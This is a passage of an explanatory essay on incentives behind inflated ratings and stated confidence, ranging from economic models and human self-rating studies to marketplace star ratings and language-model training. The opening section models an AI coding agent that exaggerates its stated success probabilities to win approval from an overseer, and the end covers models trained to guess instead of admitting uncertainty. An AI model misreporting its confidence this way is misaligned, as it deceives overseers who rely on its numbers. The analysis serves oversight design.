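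Take an AI agent that writes changes to a company's software and states the probability that each change will work. An overseer either lets the change through or sends it to a human reviewer, and in both cases somebody later finds out whether it worked. The agent's reward during training depends on its accuracy and on how often the overseer lets its changes through. If p is its own probability and r its report, it maximises

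−β(r − p)² + γq(r),

where β is the weight on accuracy, γ is the value of approval, and q(r) is the chance of approval after a report of r. The first term is the loss from misreporting under the Brier score. Only the ratio γ/β affects the best report.

The simplest approval rule is q(r) = r, under which the overseer approves 70% of the changes rated 70%, chosen at random. The agent's best report is then

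r = p + γ/(2β).

With γ/β = 0.1, every report short of 100% is 5 points too high. A larger weight on accuracy shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. Raising an honest report by one point adds an accuracy penalty of only 0.0001β, while the extra chance of approval adds a benefit of 0.001β. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and the benefit only in proportion to it, so the net benefit peaks at some point above the truth.

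An overseer who knows the ratio can subtract 5 points and read a report of 70% as a credence of 65%. Lovén and Tarkoma note that publishing the ratio would let everyone who sees the reports make the same correction. The bottom 95% of the scale can be recovered this way, but all credences of 95% and above become reports of 100%. If the overseer knows only that γ/β is between 0 and 0.2, a report of 70% could come from any credence between 60% and 70%.

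The pooling at the top depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, pays the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to what actually happened. It therefore imposes an unlimited penalty on an agent that reports 100% and turns out to be wrong. Applying Lovén and Tarkoma's general formula to this score gives

p = r − (γ/β)r(1 − r).

With γ/β = 0.1, an agent that reports 50% has a credence of 47.5%, and one that reports 90% has a credence of 89.1%. Only an agent that is completely certain reports 100%. The correction depends on the report, but the overseer can recover every credence.

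### A bar at 70%

Few overseers approve in proportion to a number. Suppose instead that this one lets a change through if the agent rates it at 70% or more and sends everything else to review. Return to the Brier score and let γ/β be 0.09. An agent with a credence below 70% can report honestly and forgo approval, or report exactly 70% and lose β(0.7 − p)² in accuracy. Approval is worth the loss if

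(0.7 − p)² ≤ 0.09,

which holds for every p from 0.4 upwards. Agents below 40% and above 70% report honestly. Everything in between becomes 70%, and the agent never gives a number from 40% to just under 70%.

If γ/β falls to 0.04, the agent raises its report to 70% only if its credence is at least 50%. "70% sure" now means something different, although the agent's beliefs and the scoring rule are the same. If credences are spread evenly and match the true success rates, changes rated exactly 70% work about 55% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

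An overseer who knows the ratio can't undo this distortion, as they could the 5 points added under proportional approval. They can work out only that a report of 70% comes from somewhere between 40% and 70%. Increasing the weight on accuracy narrows this range slowly, because its width is √(γ/β). Shrinking it from 30 points to 3 would take a hundredfold increase, whereas a tenfold increase would shrink the constant shift under proportional approval by the same factor.

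### Good decisions from false numbers

The overseer may not mind if agents exaggerate. Suppose that letting through a change that works saves £30 of a reviewer's time, while letting through one that fails costs £20 to repair. If p is the chance that a change works, he breaks even when 30p = 20(1 − p), or p = 0.4, so he wants to let through every change with a better chance than that and no others. With γ/β = 0.09, he can do this by setting the bar at 70%. Every agent with a credence above 40% will claim at least 70%, while an agent below 40% would lose more than it gained by claiming that much. The overseer therefore makes the same decisions as he would if he knew their credences.

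Lovén and Tarkoma call the bar that achieves this the reserve. Under the Brier score, it equals the break-even point plus √(γ/β), here 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The overseer doesn't need to know how common good and bad changes are, because the bar only has to make an agent with a credence of exactly 40% indifferent between pretending and telling the truth. If γ/β is 0.04, a bar at 70% wrongly sends changes with credences between 40% and 50% to review, so the overseer should lower it to 60%. If the ratio exceeds 0.36, no bar is high enough, since some agents with credences below 40% would claim even 100%.

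The table compares approval rules for γ/β = 0.09, again assuming that credences are accurate and evenly spread from 0 to 100%. Gains are averages over all changes, relative to reviewing every change.

| Which reports the overseer approves | Changes that get through | Credence behind a report of 70% | Gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 70% | £5.00 |
| A share equal to the report | More of those with high credences | 65.5% | £6.86 |
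| 40% and above | Credence 10% and above | 70% | £6.75 |
| A share rising from none at 45% to all at 70% | Some from 36% to 52%, all above | 52–70% | £8.93 |
| 70% and above | Credence 40% and above | 40–70% | £9.00 |

An overseer who took the numbers at face value would set his bar at his break-even point of 40%. He would then let through every change with a credence of 10% or more and lose a quarter of the possible gain. Proportional approval leaves almost every report readable but does hardly better, because it lets through some bad changes and holds back some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict between readable reports and good decisions is general. If the chance of approval follows a straight line across the whole scale, the rule cannot sort agents perfectly. Under any rule that does sort them perfectly, agents with credences between the break-even point and the reserve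 all give the same report, so those reports cannot all be true.

The conflict is less severe if the overseer will accept slightly worse decisions. Under the rule in the fourth row, agents with credences between 36% and 52% report 18 points more than they believe, and he can subtract those points. This rule costs him 7p more per change than the bar at 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a perfect rule must be steep enough. In this example, approval must rise on average by at least 6.7 points for each point of the report over some stretch below the reserve. For rules that fall just short of that steepness, the smallest possible loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall.

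A perfect rule can also raise the probability of approval gradually. In the same example, the overseer could approve a report r between 40% and 70% with probability (r − 0.4)²/0.09. For an agent with a credence of 40%, the extra chance of approval from a higher report in this range exactly offsets the loss of accuracy. An agent with a credence between 40% and 70% loses less accuracy by exaggerating, so it reports 70%. An agent with a credence below 40% loses more, so it reports honestly. These are the same reports the agents would send if the overseer approved only reports of at least 70%.

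These results assume that the agent knows the rule. Boutilier observes that keeping the decision rule secret reduces the incentive to misreport without removing it, and the two worked cases illustrate why. An agent that thinks the bar is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale expects its chance of approval to equal its report, so it adds a constant 4.5 points, as under proportional approval. The overseer could then set his actual bar at 44.5%, approve exactly the right changes, and still recover almost every credence. But if he used the same bar during training, the agent's reports would adapt to it, and any credence of 14.5% or higher would then get a change through.

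### Who else relies on the number

A bar at the reserve protects only the overseer, and only from the distortion he designed it for. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish uses where the report only affects whether something is approved from uses where someone relies on the number itself. Their examples of the latter include a triage score that a clinician reads, forecasts that someone averages, and reports that determine a premium. Suppose an insurer prices the software changes in the example by their stated risk. For a change rated exactly 70%, it would charge for a 30% chance of failure when the true chance averages 45%. Averaging more reports wouldn't help, since the agents all exaggerate in the same direction.

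The insurer might find the error in its records. If changes rated 70% work 55% of the time, fewer than 50 outcomes will usually be enough to distinguish the gap from chance. Detecting the constant shift of 4.5 points takes more than 400. In general, the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations can go undetected for a long time.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove their results for an agent that always gives the report with the highest expected reward. They acknowledge that an overseer would have to know γ and β, which depend on how a developer trained the agent, and that their model covers only one decision about one task. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with a reward for autonomy produces agents like this.

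The model also assumes that someone scores the agent whether or not the overseer approves. That assumption fits software changes, which a reviewer can test, but not job applicants, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done. Suppose a manager hires applicants who report at least 70% and pays only those he hires, giving each £1 minus her Brier score. Even an applicant with no chance of success expects 51p from reporting 70%, and she gets nothing if he rejects her, so every applicant whose credence is below 70% reports 70%. Now suppose he instead charges new employees their Brier score and pays nothing for accuracy. If the job itself is worth only 9p to them, nobody with a credence below 90% applies. Adding a fixed sum to a proper score doesn't change which report is best when everyone is scored, but when only those hired are scored, it can change who applies.

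### When nothing rewards accuracy

Most people who rate themselves in an interview or on a form are never scored on their accuracy, so they face no penalty for exaggerating. If approval is all or nothing and every rater wants it, they all give whatever number secures it, and the reader learns nothing. A number can still be informative if the rater's interests partly agree with the reader's.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this situation, which economists call cheap talk. Suppose a manager is deciding what share of a firm's payroll accounts to give a new employee. The employee knows her ability t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager would like the share to equal t, but the employee would like it to equal t + 0.05. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual share and the one they prefer.

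If the manager took her number literally, she would add 0.05 to it, and if he subtracted 0.05, she would add 0.10. No correction recovers her ability, because she can report any number as easily as any other. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy alone, she reveals only which of several intervals contains her ability.

An employee at the boundary between two intervals must be equally happy with the shares that the two neighbouring messages bring. Since she wants slightly more than her ability warrants, each interval has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Three intervals with widths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 fill the scale if L = 0.133, which puts the cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth interval would not fit, because the extra widths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the scale has length 1.

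The manager responds to the three messages with shares of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An employee of ability 0.47 would like a share of 0.52, which is equally far from the upper two. Employees just above this cut-off therefore prefer the highest message, and those just below it prefer the middle one. Employees of ability 0.5 and 0.95 send the same message, even if the firm offers ten thousand possible ratings.

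As in Lewis's signalling game, any three labels would work if the manager knows what each one means. He also has to know how many messages employees are using, because there is a second equilibrium with only two messages and a cut-off at 0.4. In a third, uninformative equilibrium, he ignores everything employees say. The same word can therefore mean "above 0.47" in one firm and "above 0.4" in another, even if the employees and incentives are identical. If the bias reaches 0.25, only the uninformative equilibrium remains.

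Even three vague messages reduce the manager's average squared error from 0.083, if he learns nothing, to 0.016. If he let the employee choose her own share, the error would be only 0.0025, because she would always take exactly 0.05 too much. In this example, the manager does better by letting the biased expert decide than by asking her for a number and deciding himself.

### Claims that cost something

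Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied situations between cheap talk and a full accuracy payment. People may have reason not to lie because an audit could expose it, because falsifying records takes work, or because they dislike lying. His example is a stock analyst whose brokerage does business with the company she rates. Her employer gains from a favourable recommendation, but her future pay and reputation also depend on accuracy.

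Suppose that an employee who claims an ability m when hers is t also bears a cost of k(m − t)². Unlike Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer, Kartik's reader doesn't commit to a rule beforehand. The manager hears the claim, infers what he can from it and does what then seems best. In the equilibrium Kartik describes, employees of low and middling ability exaggerate by predictable amounts, and the manager works back to the truth. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 1, his formula for this part of the scale is

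t = m − 0.05(1 − e^(−20m)).

A claim of 0.7 therefore means an ability of 0.65. The exaggeration is close to 0.05 over most of the scale and shrinks to zero at the bottom. Nobody can claim more than 1, so everyone with an ability above about 0.93 claims exactly 1, and the manager can't tell them apart.

If the penalty for lying is a quarter as large, the same claim of 0.7 means about 0.51, and the pooling at the top begins at about 0.80. As the penalty shrinks further, more employees make the highest claim. But even a moderate penalty (k = 0.25 or above) makes the manager better off listening to the employee than letting her choose her own share, which reverses the result for cheap talk.

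Kartik points out that readers who believe what they are told can also discourage exaggeration. An employee who tells a trusting manager that her ability is 0.9 may be given more accounts than even she wanted. Because she fears being taken literally, her claims remain informative for more sceptical managers.

The exaggeration deceives nobody in this equilibrium, but employees would all be better off if everyone stopped exaggerating and the manager stopped correcting for it. No employee can gain by stopping alone. With k = 1, the manager would mistake an employee of ability 0.65 who claimed 0.65 for someone of ability 0.60 who had exaggerated by the usual amount.

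### Honest raters

These problems affect even an honest rater, whose number is her credence whatever she stands to gain. Her rating is true on the view that a rating reports a mental state, but the reader sees only the number, and what he can learn from it depends on how much exaggeration he expects from others. The employee who truthfully claims 0.65 therefore loses accounts because other people, whom she may never have met, exaggerate.

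Honest raters could still make claims more credible if there were enough of them. Ying Chen examined this possibility in a 2007 model where some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they are told. According to Kartik's summary, the strategic senders still inflate their claims.

Suppose that half of the changes in the software example come from agents that always report their credence, and that the overseer can't tell which agents these are. γ/β is still 0.09 and the break-even point is still 40%. With the bar at 70%, he makes the right decision about every strategic agent but wrongly refuses honest agents with credences between 40% and 70%. An honest agent with a credence of 60% has to wait for review, while a strategic agent with a credence of 45% gets its change through.

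The overseer might notice that any report of 60% must come from an honest agent, because strategic agents never give that number. But if he began approving such reports, strategic agents would start giving them too. To keep the approval threshold where it is, he has to refuse changes he knows are good.

His gain falls from £9.00 to £7.88 per change. The best single bar is now at 55%, which earns him £8.44. It wrongly refuses honest agents between 40% and 55% and wrongly approves strategic agents between 25% and 40%. The gradual rule, which approves with probability (r − 0.4)²/0.09 between 40% and 70%, also earns him £8.44. It still sorts strategic agents perfectly and gives the honest agent at 60% a 44% chance of approval.

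The overseer would earn the full £9.00 with a bar at 40% if all the agents were honest, or with a bar at 70% if all were strategic. He earns less when the two groups are mixed, even though half of the numbers he receives are true. If he could identify the honest agents, for instance through audits, he could set a separate bar for each group and earn more.

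## How people rate themselves and each other when the rating pays

The overseer in the software example could correct an agent's number because he knew how much approval was worth to the agent. Nobody knows how much it is worth to a job applicant, but researchers can still measure how much a payoff changes people's ratings by asking some people to rate themselves for an employer and others to answer the same question in private.

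In *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, Exley and Kessler (2022) gave online workers in the United States 20 multiple-choice questions on maths and science, with up to 30 seconds for each. The workers then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that they had performed well on the test. They rated themselves again after learning how many questions they had answered correctly and how that compared with 100 other people.

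In the main version, 302 participants knew that an "employer", who was another participant, might see one of their ratings and nothing else about them. An employer who turned a worker down kept 100 cents, and the worker got 25. An employer who hired the worker paid a wage of 25 to 100 cents out of the 100 cents and earned 5 cents for each of the worker's correct answers. A worker with 10 correct answers was therefore worth hiring at any wage below 50 cents, but one with four was not worth hiring even at the lowest wage. The test was already over, so workers could change only their rating.

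In the private version, 304 people answered the same questions for a fixed 25 cents, with no mention of an employer. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the difference between the two average ratings measures the effect of the payoff. Exley and Kessler's *Online Appendix for The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion* reports a difference of 6.3 points for men and 7.9 points for women before they knew their scores, and 7.8 and 9.2 points afterward. Knowing the exact score did not shrink the difference, presumably because a rating like "I performed well, 70 out of 100" isn't false at any score.

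Men and women also rated themselves differently, and this gap was larger than the effect of the payoff. Women rated themselves 12.7 points lower than men with the same score when an employer would see the rating, and 13.5 points lower in private. Learning the scores reduced the gap but didn't close it. The table shows the gap in several versions of the experiment. A minus sign means women gave the higher ratings.

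| Version | People | Gap before scores were known | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees one rating | 302 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Employer may also learn the score | 294 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Private | 304 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Private, with the average rating given by equal scorers | 298 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| Private, scores known from the start | 597 | – | 8.5 |
| Private, rating another worker | 597 | – | −0.3 |
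| Private, verbal test | 305 | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The payoff raised ratings by an average of seven or eight points, with about the same increase for men and women. A reader who knew this could subtract that amount from every rating made for an employer and get the average right. But each person took part in only one version, so the averages don't show whether everyone added seven points or a third of them added 20. In the second case, the subtraction would be wrong for everybody. The similarity between men and women is also uncertain. The standard error on the difference in their responses is 4 points, so women may have raised their ratings for the employer by up to about 10 points more than men, or up to 6 points less.

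Men and women rated themselves on different scales even when nothing was at stake. A man and a woman who both knew they had answered 10 questions correctly typically gave themselves different ratings. Telling participants the average self-rating of people with their score did not narrow the gap. The gap was, if anything, larger in that version than in the private version run alongside it, though the difference could be due to chance.

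Exley and Kessler reject the explanation that women have stricter standards in general. When participants rated the performance of another worker with the same score as their own, women's ratings were almost identical to men's. Women rated the other worker about 3 points lower than men did on two further questions, about applying for and succeeding in a job that required doing well on the test, but they rated themselves 17 to 19 points lower than men did. There was also no gender gap in self-ratings on a test of verbal skills, which people tend to associate with women.

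The gap has two possible explanations. Both sexes may report their opinions faithfully, with women thinking less of a score of 10 when it is their own. Or women may hold the same opinion as men and express it more modestly. The private version removes any financial reason for modesty or boasting, but people may keep habits they learned where ratings do matter. Ratings on an open scale can't distinguish between the two explanations. Participants could also claim any bonus from 0 to 100 cents that they thought their performance deserved, and women claimed only 0.9 cents less than men with the same score, a difference well within chance. This hints that the scale matters, since everyone agrees on what a cent is. But participants were paid whatever they claimed, so they may have treated the claim as a different question.

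The 298 employers were about one percentage point more likely to hire a worker for each extra point in the worker's self-rating. As a result, women were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to be hired than men who had done equally well. These employers did not know the workers' sex. In a later round, Exley and Kessler told participants the average self-ratings of men and women and paid them for predicting the two groups' average scores. The scores were similar, but participants predicted that the men had done better, so they did not correct for the gap in self-ratings.

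The employers, who were paying for correct answers, might have been more sceptical if they had known how loosely the ratings followed performance. Exley and Kessler's appendix pools all the versions in which people rated their own maths and science performance. Before learning their scores, men rated themselves about half a point lower for each additional correct answer, while women rated themselves about one point higher. When people who scored no better than guessing are left out, each additional correct answer went with a rating half a point higher for men and nearly 3 points higher for women. Ratings followed beliefs much more closely. Among people with equal scores, each additional question they believed they had answered correctly went with a rating 3.5 points higher for men and 4.9 points higher for women.

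### "Better than average"

Many surveys avoid an open scale by asking people to compare themselves with others. In the best known, from 1981, Ola Svenson asked drivers to rank themselves against the other participants, and 82.5% of the Americans claimed to be among the most skilful 30%. Psychologists have usually taken such results as proof of overconfidence, because only 30% of people can be in the top 30%.

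Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra challenged this inference in 2011. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, restate the argument and test it. They first point out that a person's answer has no clear meaning when he is unsure of his own skill. For example, a man who has never taken an IQ test might think there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. He can reasonably say that he is above average, because he is more likely than not to be above the median of 100. He can just as reasonably say that he is below average, because his expected IQ is 97. A reader who sees only his answer can't tell whether he based it on his chance of being above the median or on his expected IQ.

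They also argue that most people can be right to think they are probably better than most. Suppose a third of drivers are bad, a third middling and a third good, with an 80%, 40% and zero chance of an accident in their first year. Nobody knows at the start which kind of driver they are. After a year, 60% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them has a 5/9 chance of being good, a 1/3 chance of being middling and a 1/9 chance of being bad. Each should conclude that they are probably in the top third, so 60% of drivers place themselves there without anybody making a mistake.

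The probabilities behind these claims still average to exactly one third. The 60% of drivers who say they are probably in the top third each have a 5/9 chance of being there, and the other 40%, who had an accident, know that they are not good, so the average is 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 0 = 1/3. The survey answer doesn't record these probabilities, because "probably in the top third" means 5/9 here but could equally mean 51% or 99%.

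Benoît and colleagues prove a limit on such claims. If a fraction x of people each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, where q is greater than y, their beliefs can all be rational only if qx is no greater than y. Nearly everyone can rationally believe they have a slightly better than even chance of being in the top half, but at most 60% can believe this about the top 30%. Svenson's 82.5% exceeds that limit if each driver meant "at least an even chance", but is within the limit for a 36% chance. The drivers might have meant either of these, or neither.

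People may still misjudge themselves. Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments with easy quizzes that could detect real errors, and in both, too many people placed themselves too high, though not every test they applied showed this. They cite two other sound experiments that agree and two that found no such bias. In one of their own experiments, participants chose whether to try to win $10 by ranking high enough on the quiz or by drawing a blue chip from a bag with known odds. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be a preference for betting on oneself.

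### Self-ratings at school and at work

Self-ratings can be useful even if people don't use exactly the same scale, as long as better performers tend to rate themselves higher. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses covering abilities from academic work to sport and found an average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

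If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Self-ratings matched performance more closely when people rated a specific skill and the task was familiar, which fits the advice to tie a scale to an event.

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Heike Heidemeier and Klaus Moser compared employees' ratings of their own job performance with their supervisors' ratings. The correlation was 0.22, and employees rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. Supervisors' ratings also contain errors, which account for some of the disagreement. Correcting for unreliable measurement in both sets of ratings raises the correlation to about a third.

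These correlations do not by themselves show that anyone exaggerates. If every employee added 15 points to an honest rating, the correlation would stay the same, because the differences between their ratings would not change. A low correlation can come from honest ignorance, from different uses of the scale, or from exaggeration that varies from person to person. An earlier review, by Paul Mabe and Stephen West in 1982, suggests that circumstances matter. Self-ratings agreed better with performance when people expected someone to check them and when the instructions promised anonymity. Both conditions give people less reason to exaggerate, since a check could expose them and an anonymous rating can't benefit them.

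Job applicants describe themselves more favourably on personality tests than other people do. Test-takers rate how much they agree with statements about being organised, calm or sociable, and the flattering answer is usually obvious. Scott Birkeland and colleagues found in a 2006 meta-analysis that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The gap is largest on the traits that nearly every employer wants. Part of it could be real, since people who apply for jobs may differ from those who don't.

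In 2007, Richard Griffith and colleagues tested the same people twice, first as job applicants and later with instructions to answer honestly. They estimated that between 30% and 50% of applicants had raised their scores. Since only some applicants exaggerate, the employer can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and honest applicants rank lower than they otherwise would.

Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan offered contrary evidence in the same year. They followed 5,266 people who reapplied to an employer six months after it had rejected them. At most 5.2% improved their score on any scale, and scores fell about as often as they rose. This shows that applicants did not exaggerate more after a rejection, though it might have given them reason to try harder to impress. The study provides little evidence of how much they exaggerated to begin with, because they wanted the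 job both times, and a constant exaggeration would have produced the same stable scores.

### Rating other people

A manager may benefit from rating a subordinate generously. A low rating can deny the subordinate a raise and leave the manager with a resentful colleague, while a rating that only researchers will see has no such effect. In 1997, I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams combined 22 comparisons of appraisals made for decisions such as pay and promotion with appraisals made for research or employee training. The appraisals made for such decisions were a third of a standard deviation higher on average, which puts the average one above about 63% of the others.

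The difference was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates than in laboratory studies, where students often rate people they will never meet again. So the size of the correction depends on what the rater stands to lose by giving a low rating. A personnel department that applied the average correction from published research would correct some managers' ratings too little and others' too much. It could still compare employees who have the same manager, if that manager is equally generous to all of them.

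Students who mark each other's work often agree well with their teachers. Nancy Falchikov and Judy Goldfinch found an average correlation of 0.69 between peer and teacher marks in a 2000 meta-analysis, and Hongli Li and colleagues found 0.63 in a 2016 meta-analysis of later studies. At these correlations, if you compare two essays, the one with the higher peer mark is also the one the teacher prefers a little under three times in four. Self-ratings are much less accurate than this, though a correlation doesn't show whether students raise everyone's marks by the same amount.

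Li and colleagues found closer agreement when markers were assigned at random, which leaves students less able to favour friends. They also found closer agreement when markers were named, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are most candid when nobody can trace a mark to them. Perhaps named markers take more care. But the comparison is between courses that differed in many other ways, so it can't show whether anonymity made students careless.

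Raters give lower scores when they compete for money with the people they rate. Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing studied this in 2016 with the Art Exhibition Game. Participants made pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and scored each other's submissions. Pictures with high enough scores were displayed and earned money. In one version each displayed picture earned a fixed amount, while in the other the pictures displayed in an exhibition shared a fixed sum.

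Suppose £12 is split equally among three pictures on display, one of them the reviewer's, so she gets £4. If her score helps a fourth picture into the exhibition, she gets £3. Keeping that picture out with a low score therefore saves her £1, whatever she thinks of it, but would save her nothing in the first version.

Competition led to more unfair reviews, less agreement between reviewers and more rejections, but also to more varied and innovative pictures. To test whether the reviewers had simply become more demanding, the researchers collected more than 23,000 ratings from outsiders with nothing at stake. The average quality of the displayed pictures had not improved, because reviewers were also rejecting more good pictures. A competing reviewer gains only by marking down her rivals, so a score of 4 could come from a competitor who liked the picture or from a disinterested reviewer who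 didn't.

### Star ratings in online marketplaces

Customers usually gain nothing directly from the ratings they give online sellers, yet on many sites almost every rating is perfect. In early 2017, nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago received five stars. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) uses nearly ten years of records from a large website where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Employers there rate the freelancer from one to five stars after each job, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for holiday homes.

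The service may simply have improved, because bad freelancers left or the website became better at matching people with jobs. Five stars would then mean the same as before, but ratings would still become less useful as more freelancers reached the top of the scale, where good and excellent work get the same score. Alternatively, employers may have begun to give five stars for work that would once have earned four.

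To separate better service from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside the stars as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a statistical model on comments from a short period early in the records to predict how many stars typically went with a given text at the time, then applied it to later comments. If ratings averaged 4.0 stars in the early period and 4.8 in a later one, and the model predicted 4.3 from the later comments, 0.3 of the 0.8-star rise would count as better service, because it goes with more favourable comments. The other 0.5 would count as lower standards, which they call inflation.

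A December 2020 version of the paper also reports that employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The estimated share of the increase in ratings due to inflation differs between versions of the paper. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017) gives at least 35–45%, and the 2019 and 2020 versions give more than 50%. In the abstract of the published article (2022), Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the increase to inflation without giving a figure. A fair summary is that about half the increase came from lower standards and half from better service. Any more exact split would depend on details of the method.

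Filippas and colleagues argue that their method, if anything, underestimates rating inflation, because employers may also have become more generous in their comments, which the model would count as better service. This holds if comments drifted in the same direction as stars. But comments are also ratings, on an open scale of words instead of numbers, and they could have become harsher. If freelancers really improved, employers used to good work might have started to call "terrible" what they would have called "poor" in 2008, and a higher star rating for "terrible" work would then be accurate.

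The second check compares public ratings with private ones. In April 2013 the website began also asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and promised that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone did the reverse. In June 2014 the website replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10, and over the following months the private scores fell while the public ratings for the same jobs continued to rise, which better service can't explain.

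The published percentages also allow one to work out what a public rating meant to a reader who knew all this.

| Public rating | Share of ratings | Employers who privately would not hire again |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.75 stars | 81% | 5% |
| Above 3.75, up to 4.75 | 11% | 33% |
| 3.75 or lower | 8% | 91% |

A newcomer who takes four stars out of five to mean "good" is badly misled, since a third of the employers in that range regretted their choice. An experienced reader can recover a good deal more. He can treat 3.75 stars as a warning and anything near five as mildly good news, which cuts the chance of a dissatisfied employer from 15% to 5%. But about a quarter of all the dissatisfied employers are among those who gave a near-perfect rating, and he has no way of finding them. (These figures are approximate, because Filippas and colleagues also found that employers with bad private opinions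 were more likely to leave no public rating at all.)

### Why the ratings kept rising

Employers' reluctance to hurt or annoy freelancers explains why public ratings are higher than private ones, but not why public ratings kept rising for years. Filippas and colleagues argue that the rise continued because generosity changes what each number means, which gives the next employer a reason to be even more generous.

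Suppose that 80 of every 100 jobs go well and 20 go badly, and that employers at first give five stars to 40 of the good jobs, four stars to the other 40 and three stars to the bad ones. Four stars then means that the job went well. Now half of the employers with bad jobs take pity and give four stars. Of the 50 jobs with four stars, 10 went badly, and future employers begin to hesitate over four-star freelancers. To avoid hurting the freelancer, 30 of the employers who were quite pleased and would have given four stars now give five. That leaves 20 jobs with four stars, half of which went badly. Four stars is now a bad rating, and employers who gave it out of pity must give five if they still want to be kind.

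Filippas and colleagues build a model on this idea in which everyone eventually gets good ratings, even though employers also get some satisfaction from telling the truth. In the theories of inflated language described earlier, exaggeration can settle at a constant level that everyone sees through, but here it grows until ratings reach the top of the scale. The model also predicts less inflation when raters have little to do with the person they rate. Filippas and colleagues suggest that this is why ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out.

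An employer might rate a freelancer generously out of fear or kindness. The freelancer can't retaliate against a bad rating with one of his own, because the website shows neither side's rating until both have rated or 14 days have passed. He can still complain or refuse further work, and in a survey by the website, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to give a better public rating. Preventing retaliatory ratings does not seem to be enough to stop generous ones. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of Airbnb, where revealing both reviews at the same time reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2%.

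After collecting private scores for ten months, the website began to publish them as averages over several employers. A freelancer could now lose work because of a bad private score, but usually could not tell who had given it. The scores started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. If employers had feared only the freelancer's anger, the scores should have stayed where they were. Filippas and colleagues calculated that if the rise continued at the same rate, the average would reach the maximum of 10 in about seven years.

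They conclude that employers did not want to harm the freelancers' prospects. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The website made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private. Some employers may also have doubted that averaging would keep them anonymous, and it would not have if everyone in a batch had given the lowest score. If kindness is the main cause, though, anonymity can't make employers as candid as they were in private, because they know that a low score will lose the freelancer work even if he never learns who gave it.

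## How training shapes the confidence a model states

Employers who gave a freelancer a generous rating knew how it would affect him. But training can make a language model give some numbers more often than others even if the model has no information about why, or about what those numbers lead to.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its penalty is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gave too much probability to some broad class of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, and training finds improvements this simple. The paper reprints a chart from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, in which the pretrained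 model's probabilities for options A to D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often each option was right. The match was worse after the second stage, in which developers trained the model with rewards (reinforcement learning).

The chart shows probabilities inside the model, not the confidence it states. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the confidence that human writers express, because the model learns to predict the number a writer would have put in a phrase like "90% sure". Whether its numbers come to describe how likely its own answers are to be right depends on what developers reward later.

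### One point for a right answer

The simplest reward gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model earns the same reward whether it states 5% or 95% confidence. "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

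The same incentive can affect a model through selection. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who releases whichever version scores highest on such tests will favour versions that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

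p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

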